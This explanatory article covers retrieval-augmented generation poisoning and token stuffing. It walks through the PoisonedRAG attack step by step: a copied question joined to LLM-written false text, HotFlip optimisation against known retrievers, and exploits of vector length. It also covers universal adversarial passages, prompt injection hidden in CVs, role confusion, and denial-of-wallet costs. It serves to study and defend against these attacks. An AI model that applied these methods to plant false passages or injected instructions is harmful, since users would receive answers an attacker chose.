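# Retrieval-augmented generation poisoning and token-stuffing attacks on LLM applications

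## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and where can outside text enter it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which software fetches relevant texts from a collection and gives them to a large language model (LLM) along with the question. Developers use it to compensate for training data that ends at some date and is often thin in specialist fields such as medicine. They also use it to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that use RAG. Companies also build RAG systems over their own manuals, contracts and support records.

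Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives whoever writes the documents some influence over the answers. RAG poisoning means planting or altering texts in the collection so that the system retrieves them and they change the output. The attacker does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In token stuffing, the attacker supplies so much text, or such repetitive text, that its amount, more than its meaning, changes the output or exhausts the service. Both attacks act on the text that an application gives the model.

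### From question to answer

A RAG system has a knowledge base (the collection of texts), a retriever (the component that searches it) and a generator (the language model that writes the answer). Zou and colleagues illustrate the process with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and this section uses the same example.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. The system later searches these passages and passes them to the generator, rather than whole documents. A neural network called an encoder converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, often called a vector database. If an attacker plants a long document, each of its passages competes for retrieval separately, and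 a passage that makes sense only next to the paragraph before it may reach the generator without that paragraph.

When the question comes in, the retriever embeds it as well, with the same encoder or with a second one trained alongside it. It then scores every passage T against the question Q:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the two encoders and Sim is a measure of similarity between two lists of numbers. Two measures are common. Write q for the question's embedding and p for the passage's, each with n numbers. The dot product multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

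q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, which leaves only the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

An example with two numbers per embedding shows how dot product and cosine similarity can differ. Suppose the question's embedding is (3, 4) and two passages have embeddings (4, 3) and (8, 0). Both passages have a dot product of 24 with the question, so they tie on that measure. Their cosine similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 24/40 = 0.6, so the first ranks well above the second. They tie on dot product because it also increases with vector length, and the second passage's vector is longer. If a system scales all its embeddings to length 1, as many do, the two measures give the same ranking.

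Similarity measures only how well a passage matches the question. Neither formula has a term for who wrote the passage, how old it is or whether it is true, though a system can add such information as filters or extra scores.

The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, called the top k. One of the knowledge bases in Zou and colleagues' experiments held 2,681,468 texts; if k is 5, the generator receives roughly one in every 536,000. An attacker therefore has to get a planted passage into those five, rather than outweigh millions of legitimate texts.

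Many systems put a reranker, a slower but more accurate model, between the retriever and the generator. It reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. The retriever cannot read them together because it embedded the passages before the question existed. A system might fetch fifty candidates, rerank them and pass on the best five. A planted passage would then have to score well with both models.

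Finally, the application assembles the prompt, which is the full text the generator receives. It usually starts with a system prompt, where the developer gives the model its role and rules, followed by the retrieved passages and the question. In the OpenAI example, one of the passages names Sam Altman as chief executive since 2019. The prompt includes an instruction to answer based on the context, and the generator answers "Sam Altman".

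### Tokens, and why everything arrives as one stream

Language models process text in tokens. A token can be part of a word, a whole word or several words, depending on how the text is split. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might be split into "un", "believe" and "able". The model predicts one token at a time from the text so far, and it keeps no internal state between interactions. For the model to take account of an earlier message or a document, the application has to send that text again.

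All of this has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. In Anthropic's Claude developer documentation, *Context windows* lists the system prompt, every message, images and documents, tool definitions and results, and the model's answer, including the reasoning generated before it, as counting toward the limit. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output.

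What happens at the limit depends on the software. If the input alone is too long for a Claude model, Anthropic's programming interface rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the answer runs into the limit, newer models stop there and the response includes the reason. Anthropic notes that a chat interface such as claude.ai may instead manage the window "first in, first out", dropping the oldest text as new text comes in. Another option is compaction, in which the server replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Silent removal of old text is much harder for a developer to notice than an error, and the removed text may include something the application relied on.

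The context window holds the developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's web page in the same form, as tokens in one sequence. Databases deal with a similar problem by keeping commands apart from data. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, developers can use parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from interpreting a user's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking the documents as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. On this view, such measures lower the odds of an attack but cannot rule it out.

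Applications use markers to label system, user and tool text. The labels have some effect, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer where a text comes from largely by how it sounds. They built probes, which are measurements of a model's internal activity, to identify which role the model assigns to a stretch of text. Injected text that imitated a trusted role occupied the same region of the model's internal representations as text that really came from that role. In one test, they inserted fabricated reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, into user prompts and tool outputs. This attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with baselines near zero, and the degree of role confusion predicted success before the model generated any tokens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language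 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but are not a hard security boundary.

### Who can write to the sources

How exposed a RAG system is depends first on where its texts come from. The barrier to entry varies a good deal.

| Source | Who can write to it | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who can publish a site or post on one | A crawler or search tool picks up the page |
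| Wikis and encyclopedias | Registered editors, or nearly anyone in the case of Wikipedia | The edit survives until the system copies the page |
| Shared drives and company document stores | Staff, contractors and guests with editing rights | The system indexes the file |
| Support tickets, e-mails and job applications | Customers, applicants and strangers | Nothing beyond ordinary processing |
| Agent memory | The agent itself, from conversations and pages it has processed | The agent stores the text and recalls it later |
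| User input | The person typing, or the author of anything that person pastes in | Nothing |

Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They also consider fake news, malicious websites and insiders at a company with a private knowledge base. Support tickets and job applications deserve more attention than they tend to get, because companies use them to take in text from people they don't know. Agents, which are models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, add more entry points. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study by Park at the security company Trend Micro, covers agents that query databases, where an instruction in a stored record or a poisoned entry in a vector store can remain until an agent fetches it.

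The sources also differ in how long the damage lasts. A user's hostile message affects one conversation. Hostile text in a knowledge base or an agent's memory can affect every later answer that draws on it, often for people who have had no contact with the attacker.

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Zou and colleagues' threat model, the attacker picks some target questions, chooses a target answer for each, and can add a few passages per question to the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues measure the attack by its success rate, the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. The attacker cannot read the knowledge base or query the generator, but access to the retriever varies. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can compute exactly how any draft passage would score. In the black-box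 setting, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and cannot query the retriever.

White-box access is plausible. ChatRTX, a RAG application from NVIDIA, uses by default a retriever that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

The term "black-box" doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the system. An outsider attacking a public chatbot can plant a page, ask the target question, read the answer and revise the page, but Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker has no such feedback. Black-box success rates are comparable only if the experiments allowed the same queries.

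### How RAG poisoning differs from related attacks

Training-data poisoning changes a model's weights by corrupting the examples it learns from. To do this to a model from Meta or Google, an attacker has to get text into that company's training process, which Zou and colleagues consider difficult. RAG poisoning leaves the model unchanged and takes effect once the system indexes the planted text. Deleting that text ends its direct effect, though copies may survive in an agent's memory or in documents that people wrote from the tainted answers.

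In RAG poisoning, the user is normally the victim, who asks an innocent question and gets an answer that an attacker chose. This differs from jailbreaking, where the user is normally the attacker and tries to make a model produce something that its safety training would lead it to refuse.

RAG poisoning is harder to distinguish from indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, uses nearly the same CV as its example of data poisoning. Both classifications are right, because "poisoning" refers to how the text gets in, through a store that the system searches,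 and "injection" refers to the text acting as instructions once the model reads it.

Prompt injection and knowledge base poisoning can each occur without the other. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a planted instruction, that is an injection, but it involves no knowledge base. A passage planted in a knowledge base, in turn, need not contain an instruction. Zou and colleagues' running example is a passage containing the false statement that Tim Cook has been chief executive of OpenAI since 2024. A generator that repeats this is following the developer's instruction to answer from the context, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not block it.

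Zou and colleagues treat prompt injection as a weaker rival to their own method, arguing that injected instructions aren't designed to be retrieved and that detectors catch them easily. But an attacker can avoid the first problem by writing a passage that both matches the target question and contains a command.

### Token stuffing

Token stuffing has no settled definition. Writers also use the terms context flooding, context stuffing and context window overflow, sometimes interchangeably and sometimes for different things. "Context stuffing" can also mean the harmless habit of pasting whole documents into a prompt. The attacks described by these terms all depend on the quantity of text, but the terms make it easy to confuse four effects that require different evidence.

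Displacement happens when new text pushes other text out of the model's input. It requires software that trims or summarises text, such as the first-in, first-out chat window described above. An interface that rejects oversized input is not vulnerable to this form of displacement.

Dilution leaves everything in the context window but makes the relevant part a smaller share of it. Anthropic's documentation states that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, and calls this "context rot". Raschka writes in *Why context length matters* that adding every retrieved passage to a RAG prompt can bring in irrelevant or conflicting evidence and make the answer worse and more expensive. Dilution can happen without an attacker, but someone might also exploit it on purpose.

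Repetition is the use of the same token, phrase or claim many times so that the number of copies shifts the output. It doesn't require filling the context window. In a RAG system, several near-identical passages could take up most of the top-k results and make it look as if multiple sources agree on a single claim.

An exhaustion attack targets the service, and the attacker may not care what the answer says. Each token takes computing time and memory to process, and costs money. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles that rate for the full request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A 1,000-token question costs the application's owner one cent to submit, and an input of the maximum length costs $18.44, before the model has written anything. Attacks meant to run up a bill this way are called "denial of wallet" attacks.

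### How the OWASP list classifies the two attacks

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of web security flaws. Security teams use its Top 10 for LLM Applications as a common vocabulary. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3, and it has no entry called "RAG poisoning" or "token stuffing".

The OWASP entry closest to poisoning is LLM09, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which is specific to RAG systems. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, says the entry covers RAG pipelines that leak data between customers or take in poisoned documents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another vendor, reports that the entry, which ranked eighth in 2025, has not changed in scope since then. The 2025 text lists insiders, prompts, data seeding and unverified data providers as sources of poisoned data.

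A planted document could equally fall under other headings. LLM05, Data and Model Poisoning, covers manipulated embedding data as well as training data. LLM01, Prompt Injection, applies if the document contains an instruction, because that entry covers retrieved content. LLM07, Misinformation, applies if a person or another program acts on the false answer. OWASP's separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, adds an entry for Memory and Context Poisoning, which CyberSaint describes as planting false information that an agent will later treat as its own knowledge.

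OWASP's list covers token stuffing only partly. Exhaustion falls under LLM06, Unbounded Consumption, which rose from tenth place to sixth. The earlier version, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, already listed floods of inputs of varying length, inputs that repeatedly exceed the context window, and denial of wallet. According to Invicti, the new version emphasizes cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no expense. Displacement, dilution and repetition have no entry of their own and would probably fall under Prompt Injection or Misinformation, depending on the result.

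OWASP's ranks are a poor guide to how often these attacks happen. In 2026, a community vote supplied three quarters of the weight, and the other quarter came from 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, while the incident record alone would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP attributes the gap to years of defensive work that keeps successful attacks out of public databases. Under-reporting could also produce this gap, particularly for an attack whose only symptom is a plausible wrong answer. Even complete incident counts by category would not show how common RAG poisoning is, because one poisoned document could fall under any of four entries.

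## How does a planted document change an answer?

A planted document changes an answer if the retriever selects it for a question and the generator then repeats its false claim. Zou and colleagues, who presented the PoisonedRAG attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, treat these as separate requirements and build every poisoned passage to meet both. Many later studies of RAG poisoning reuse PoisonedRAG as a baseline for new attacks or as a test for defenses.

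### The attacker's objective

Call the target questions Q₁ to Q_M and their target answers R₁ to R_M. If D is the knowledge base and Γ is the full set of poisoned passages, the attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D ∪ Γ is the knowledge base with the poisoned passages added. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages the retriever selects from it for question i, and LLM(…) is the answer the generator writes from those passages. The term 1[…] equals 1 if that answer is the target answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate.

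The attacker can't solve this problem directly without access to the knowledge base and the generator, so Zou and colleagues instead derive two conditions for a single passage P.

The retrieval condition is that P ranks among the top k passages for its target question. This is necessary because the generator receives only those passages.

The generation condition is that the generator gives the target answer when P is the only passage in its context. A passage that works alone will probably also work alongside others, so the condition is a sensible rule of thumb, but it isn't strictly necessary. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) builds a test around planted passages that are meant to produce the target answer only in combination with an honest passage already in the knowledge base.

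### Why the passage has two parts

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, so a passage consisting only of "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" would rank very high for that question but give the generator no false answer to repeat. A passage needs other content to make a false claim convincing, and each addition can move its embedding away from the question's.

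Zou and colleagues deal with this by joining two pieces of text:

P = S + I

I carries the false claim and is meant to satisfy the generation condition. S must satisfy the retrieval condition without weakening the effect of I.

The attacker writes I first, using a language model. In the OpenAI example, GPT-4 produced a short item in the style of business news, reporting that Tim Cook had left Apple and become OpenAI's chief executive in 2024. The attacker then tests the text by giving it to a model as the only context and asking the target question. If the answer isn't "Tim Cook", the attacker generates another version, up to a limit of 50 attempts. The average was between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts, depending on the dataset. The attacker's model needn't be the one in the target system.

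The attack doesn't require GPT-4 either. When Zou and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B write the false texts, guided by two worked examples, the black-box attack still succeeded on 92% of target questions from one dataset, 96% from another and 79% from the third. The texts were about 30 words long, and changing their length made little difference.

In the black-box setting, S is a copy of the target question. Any reasonable retriever will place a text containing the question close to the question itself. The copied question doesn't contradict the false claim, and it may help the generator connect the claim with what the user asked. Placing S after I instead of before it changed success rates by no more than three percentage points in this setting.

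### Fitting the passage to a known retriever

A white-box attacker can search for a better S. With I held fixed, the attacker looks for

S = argmax over S′ of Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ + I) )

The attacker starts with a copy of the question and changes it piece by piece, searching for the text S′ that gives the complete passage the highest similarity score with the question.

Zou and colleagues use a method called HotFlip for the search. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) describe how it works in attacks on retrievers in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The program picks one token and computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to that token's embedding, which gives the direction in which the score would rise fastest. It multiplies this gradient by the embedding of every other token in the vocabulary to quickly estimate how good a replacement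 each would be. It then computes the actual scores for the best candidates (100 in Li and colleagues' experiments), keeps the best one if it improves the score, and repeats the procedure with another token.

The search usually produces a string of loosely connected words followed by a fluent false statement. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it took about 26 seconds per passage. They also tried TextFooler, which keeps the text readable by swapping words for synonyms. TextFooler took two to three times as long and did slightly worse on two of the three datasets.

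With PaLM 2 as the generator, the white-box attack did as well as the black-box attack on one dataset and slightly worse on the other two. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip sometimes damages the passage's meaning and that the copied question also helps meet the generation condition.

Optimising S also makes the attack depend on one retriever. Li and colleagues generated passages against one retriever and tested them on others, where most success rates were 0.0%. Their passages consisted entirely of optimised tokens, whereas a PoisonedRAG passage also contains an on-topic false text, so it would probably lose less effectiveness on a different retriever. Even so, an attacker who isn't certain which retriever a system uses has good reason to use the question itself as S instead of optimising it.

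### A worked example

Suppose a system retrieves one passage per question (k = 1). The question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" has the embedding (3, 4), and an honest passage about Sam Altman has the embedding (4, 3). These numbers are invented, and real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
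|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passage | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| False text alone (I) | (5, 0) | 15 | 0.60 |
| Copied question plus false text (S + I) | (4, 4) | 28 | 0.99 |
| False text with a suffix that lengthens its vector | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.60 |

The false text alone scores lower than the honest passage on both measures, so the user gets the right answer. Adding the question to the false text turns its vector towards the question's vector, (3, 4). The combined passage has a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 28, compared with 24 for the honest passage, and its cosine similarity is also higher, at 28 / (5 × 5.66) = 0.99. It takes the only place in the context, so the generator never receives the passage about Altman.

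The last row shows that a longer vector can also raise a passage's rank. This vector points in the same direction as that of the false text alone, 53 degrees from the question, but is twice as long. Its cosine similarity is still 0.60, but its dot product has doubled to 30, the highest in the table. Any vector in this direction longer than 8 would beat the honest passage's dot product of 24, since 5 × 8 × 0.6 = 24.

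With cosine similarity, the attacker's text outranks the legitimate passage only if its embedding lies within about 16 degrees of the question's. With the dot product, a long enough vector can outrank it at any angle below 90 degrees.

A long vector can also outrank honest passages for several questions at once. Suppose a second question has the embedding (4, −3), which is at a right angle to the first, so their similarity is zero. For this question, an honest passage at (3, −4) scores 24 and the long passage at (10, 0) scores 40. The one planted passage has now displaced the honest answers to two unrelated questions. Cosine similarity would have kept the honest passage ahead for the second question, by 0.96 to 0.80.

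### Does the similarity measure matter in practice?

Attackers can't set a passage's vector directly, so they have to find words that the encoder turns into a long one. Retrievers differ greatly in how far they allow this. Li and colleagues measured the embeddings of passages that they had optimised without using any questions. With Contriever, a retriever that Meta released and that Zou and colleagues use by default, the planted passages' embeddings had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. With Dragon+, a newer retriever that also uses the dot product, the averages were 70.87 for planted passages and 65.65 for normal ones.

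When planted passages made up 0.01% of the collection, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for more than 80% of questions with the Contriever retriever, but another retriever, Dragon+, was barely affected.

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared nine retrievers and found that those using the dot product were more vulnerable overall. When their white-box method, GASLITE, targeted one question at a time, its passages ranked first for every question. On Contriever, its passages had an average dot product of 3.45 with the question, compared with 1.41 for passages that only repeated the question.

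The similarity measure is only part of the explanation. Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found E5 easier to attack than MiniLM, and they connect this with how the embeddings are spread out. E5 packs them into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts look similar. A toxic statement unrelated to the question had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with it under E5 and 0.02 under MiniLM, so an attacker targeting E5 starts much closer to the similarity needed for retrieval. Ben-Tov and Sharif report a correlation between the spread of embeddings and vulnerability to attack, and leave open whether one causes the other.

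PoisonedRAG did about equally well under both measures. When Zou and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, black-box success on the three datasets went from 97%, 99% and 91% to 99%, 100% and 93%. This fits the worked example, where copying the question improves the direction of the vector, which helps under either measure. The white-box attack changed more on one dataset, MS-MARCO, where the poisoned share of the retrieved passages fell from 94% to 76% and success from 90% to 83%. Switching to cosine similarity removes the advantage of long vectors but is unlikely to stop an attacker who copies the question.

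### The experiments

Zou and colleagues used three standard question-answering datasets. The knowledge bases for Natural Questions and HotpotQA come from Wikipedia, and the one for MS-MARCO comes from web pages collected through Bing. The researchers drew 100 target questions from each dataset, in 10 random batches of 10 with no repeats. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked that it was wrong.

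The researchers planted five poisoned passages per question, and the system retrieved the top five passages. They prompted the generator to answer from the retrieved passages and to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't there. Without an attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO.

The table gives the attack success rates for two of the eight generators.

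| Dataset and number of honest texts | Black-box, PaLM 2 | Black-box, GPT-4 | White-box, PaLM 2 | White-box, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| HotpotQA, 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO, 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% | 90% | 91% |

The other six generators were versions of GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. Across all 48 combinations of dataset, setting and generator, the lowest success rate was 74% and every other result was at least 88%. A larger knowledge base did not offer much protection either. Zou and colleagues built a chatbot on a copy of Wikipedia split into 21,015,324 passages, and the black-box attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the target questions.

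More elaborate systems resisted the attack somewhat better. Self-RAG trains the generator to decide when to use retrieved text and to criticise its own output, while CRAG adds a small model that grades the retrieved passages. Black-box attacks succeeded against them 73% to 87% of the time. Both mainly check relevance, and poisoned passages are highly relevant. An agent that searched the knowledge base in several steps gave the target answer for 72% of Natural Questions targets, 58% of HotpotQA targets and 52% of MS-MARCO targets. Part of that drop may have occurred because the attacker copied the user's question, while the agent wrote its own search queries.

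The attack had almost no effect on other questions. The retriever fetched black-box poisoned passages for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tests a poisoned system with random questions would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

### Removing one part at a time

Zou and colleagues' comparison of PoisonedRAG with five other attacks is the best evidence that both conditions matter. Each attack planted five passages per question, and PaLM 2 generated the answers. Each cell shows the poisoned share of the retrieved passages, followed by the attack success rate.

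| What the attacker plants | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| Meaningless text optimised for retrieval | 99% / 1% | 100% / 1% | 97% / 3% |
| Meaningless text optimised to force the answer | 0% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |
| The false text alone | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| An instruction that includes the question | 73% / 62% | 99% / 93% | 75% / 71% |
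| Question plus false text (black-box PoisonedRAG) | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

The attacks in the first two rows meet the retrieval condition almost perfectly but have almost no effect on the answer, because they give the generator no false answer to repeat. The attack in the third row uses a method adapted from jailbreaking, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes a model produce a chosen output. The retriever never selected these strings because they don't resemble any question.

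On Natural Questions, the false text alone filled slightly under half of the top five retrieved places and still succeeded 69% of the time. Adding the copied question doubled that share and raised success by 28 percentage points. On HotpotQA, the false text ranked highly even without the copied question. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article and tend to name several specific things, and a text written to answer such a question probably repeats enough of them to rank highly. The false text must therefore be retrieved to work, but it does not always need a separate S to be retrieved.

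The instruction in the fifth row tells the generator directly what to answer. It did worse than PoisonedRAG on all three datasets, though on MS-MARCO it beat the false text alone. Zou and colleagues included the target question with the instruction, as in PoisonedRAG, but the retriever still selected it less often than the full PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO.

### How much depends on filling the top five

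Planting five passages when the system retrieves five helps the attacker, because the planted passages can fill every place. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, an average of 4.8 out of five. In most of these cases, the generator received almost nothing but false passages and was instructed to answer from them.

Zou and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned passages among the five. In the black-box setting on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned passage, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five. The rate with one poisoned passage is still serious, but far below 97%. Retrieving more passages also weakens the attack. When the system retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, about five of them false, the black-box attack succeeded 41% of the time.

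Attackers who can plant only one document have these lower odds of success, and researchers have since designed single-passage attacks to improve them. The main experiments also did not use a reranker between the retriever and the generator.

The choice of retriever probably helped as well. Ben-Tov and Sharif took an unrelated toxic statement, added repetitions of the question after it, and tested how often this single passage reached the top ten. With Contriever it did so for 96% of questions, the highest rate among the nine retrievers. Seven of the others had rates between 31% and 59%, and ANCE had the lowest. PoisonedRAG can do better than these rates suggest because its false text is about the right subject. When Zou and colleagues used ANCE as their retriever, black-box success on Natural Questions was still 95%.

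The target questions were also all closed, with short factual answers such as a name or a date. This makes scoring easy, but many people use RAG systems for summaries, comparisons and advice, where a false passage might bias the answer without replacing it. Zou and colleagues ran one test outside question answering, on the FEVER dataset, where the system judges whether texts support or refute a claim. The black-box attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong verdict for 97% of claims. FEVER verdicts are also short and fixed, so this result is weak evidence about open-ended answers.

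The attacker also has to guess what the user will ask. Copying the guessed question into the planted document works best if the user types the same words, but different wording weakens the attack only somewhat.

### What counts as a success

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the generated answer. This rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in reality. This counted as a success. In another, the target answer was "2" and GPT-4 wrote "two", which counted as a failure.

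When the researchers checked the Natural Questions answers by hand instead of by string matching, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2. String matching was therefore a reasonable approximation for these models.

In an October 2026 rerun of PoisonedRAG, checking answers for the target string overstated how often they endorsed the false claim, as judged by a second language model. Dahal and Xiong took PoisonedRAG passages for 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, kept Contriever as the retriever, again retrieved the top five passages, and used Llama-3-8B as the main generator. With five poisoned passages per HotpotQA question, 96 of 100 answers contained the target string, in line with the original results, but the second model judged that only 77 endorsed the claim. With one poisoned passage, 60 answers contained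 the string and 35 were judged to endorse the claim, with another 9 uncertain.

String matching counts an attack as successful even when the answer mentions the false claim only to reject it, which is a good outcome for the user. If answers from newer generators discuss conflicts between sources more often, success rates based on string matching will increasingly overstate the danger. These rates remain useful for comparison with older work, but the number of answers that endorse the false claim is closer to what a user would care about.

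### Do the results hold for newer models?

Zou and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Dahal and Xiong reran the attack and confirmed that it still works on an open model released later that year. Their result doesn't show whether the attack works on the models that companies use at the end of 2026.

Poisoning attacks seem to succeed less often on more recent models, though success rates vary a lot. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a one-passage version of PoisonedRAG and four other single-passage attacks on eight generators, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. All five were less effective on frontier models, but by different amounts, and the most effective attack on one model was often not the most effective on another. A low success rate for PoisonedRAG on a new model is therefore weak evidence that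 the model resists poisoning in general.

Newer models seem to have improved mainly at rejecting false text after it is retrieved. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) planted false technical claims in the knowledge base of agents that solve computer security challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Claude Opus 4 had accepted, but it still accepted others. When the poisoning failed, the agent had often retrieved the false text and then reasoned that it was wrong. The retriever offers little protection, because a passage written to match the question will match it regardless of which model generates the answer.

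*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that an independent reproduction of PoisonedRAG succeeded less often as the knowledge base grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand, which suggests a weakness on the retrieval side. Size alone can't explain the decline, since the attack had a success rate of at least 94% among 21 million Wikipedia passages. Perhaps the added documents covered the same narrow subject and competed more directly with the planted ones.

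*Architecture Matters* (2026) tested poisoning with GPT-5-mini on Natural Questions, a public dataset, and notes that the model probably learned many of the answers in training. A model that has already learned the right answer can check a false passage against it. It can't do this for a company's travel policy or last week's prices, which are the kind of information people build RAG systems to supply. Results on Natural Questions may therefore make new models look safer than they would be in those systems.

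A document can change a model's answer even when the model already knows the right one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested this by giving a model outdated documents on questions it answered correctly without them. Unlike the planted documents in PoisonedRAG, these were not written to deceive, but they created a similar conflict between the context and the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of questions correctly without documents, depending on the field. The outdated documents overrode its correct answers in 74 of 83 medical cases, compared with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in programming and 2 of 15 in policy. The samples outside medicine are too small to rank those fields against each other, but the medical result can't be explained by a small sample.

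## What else can planted documents be made to do?

PoisonedRAG ties each planted passage to one question and one false answer. Researchers have also built attacks that aim to reach users whatever they ask, suppress a true answer, or bias a chatbot against a rival's brand. The retrieval and generation conditions still apply, but the attacks differ a lot in how much the attacker has to know about the system.

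### Reaching many questions at once

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for passages that a retriever would fetch for questions the attacker had never seen. The attacker collects sample questions Q₁ to Q_n and searches for the passage with the highest average similarity to them:

P = argmax over P′ of (1/n) Σᵢ f_Q(Qᵢ) · f_T(P′)

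The average of these dot products equals the dot product of the passage with the average question embedding, so the attacker can optimise the passage against that average. To plant several passages, the attacker groups questions with similar embeddings and optimises one passage against each group's average. The search swaps tokens with HotFlip, as in white-box PoisonedRAG, and after 5,000 rounds the result is 50 tokens of near-gibberish.

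The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for unseen test questions from Natural Questions.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever is again the easiest retriever to attack, probably because it can give planted passages such long vectors. But with 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever in the table.

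The passages also worked in collections they were not written for. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached 94.1% of the questions in FiQA, a financial dataset. However, like other passages optimised for one retriever, they almost never worked on a different one. They also never worked against BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The attacker therefore needs the parameters of the retriever in use and, as Li and colleagues point out, a full training set of questions.

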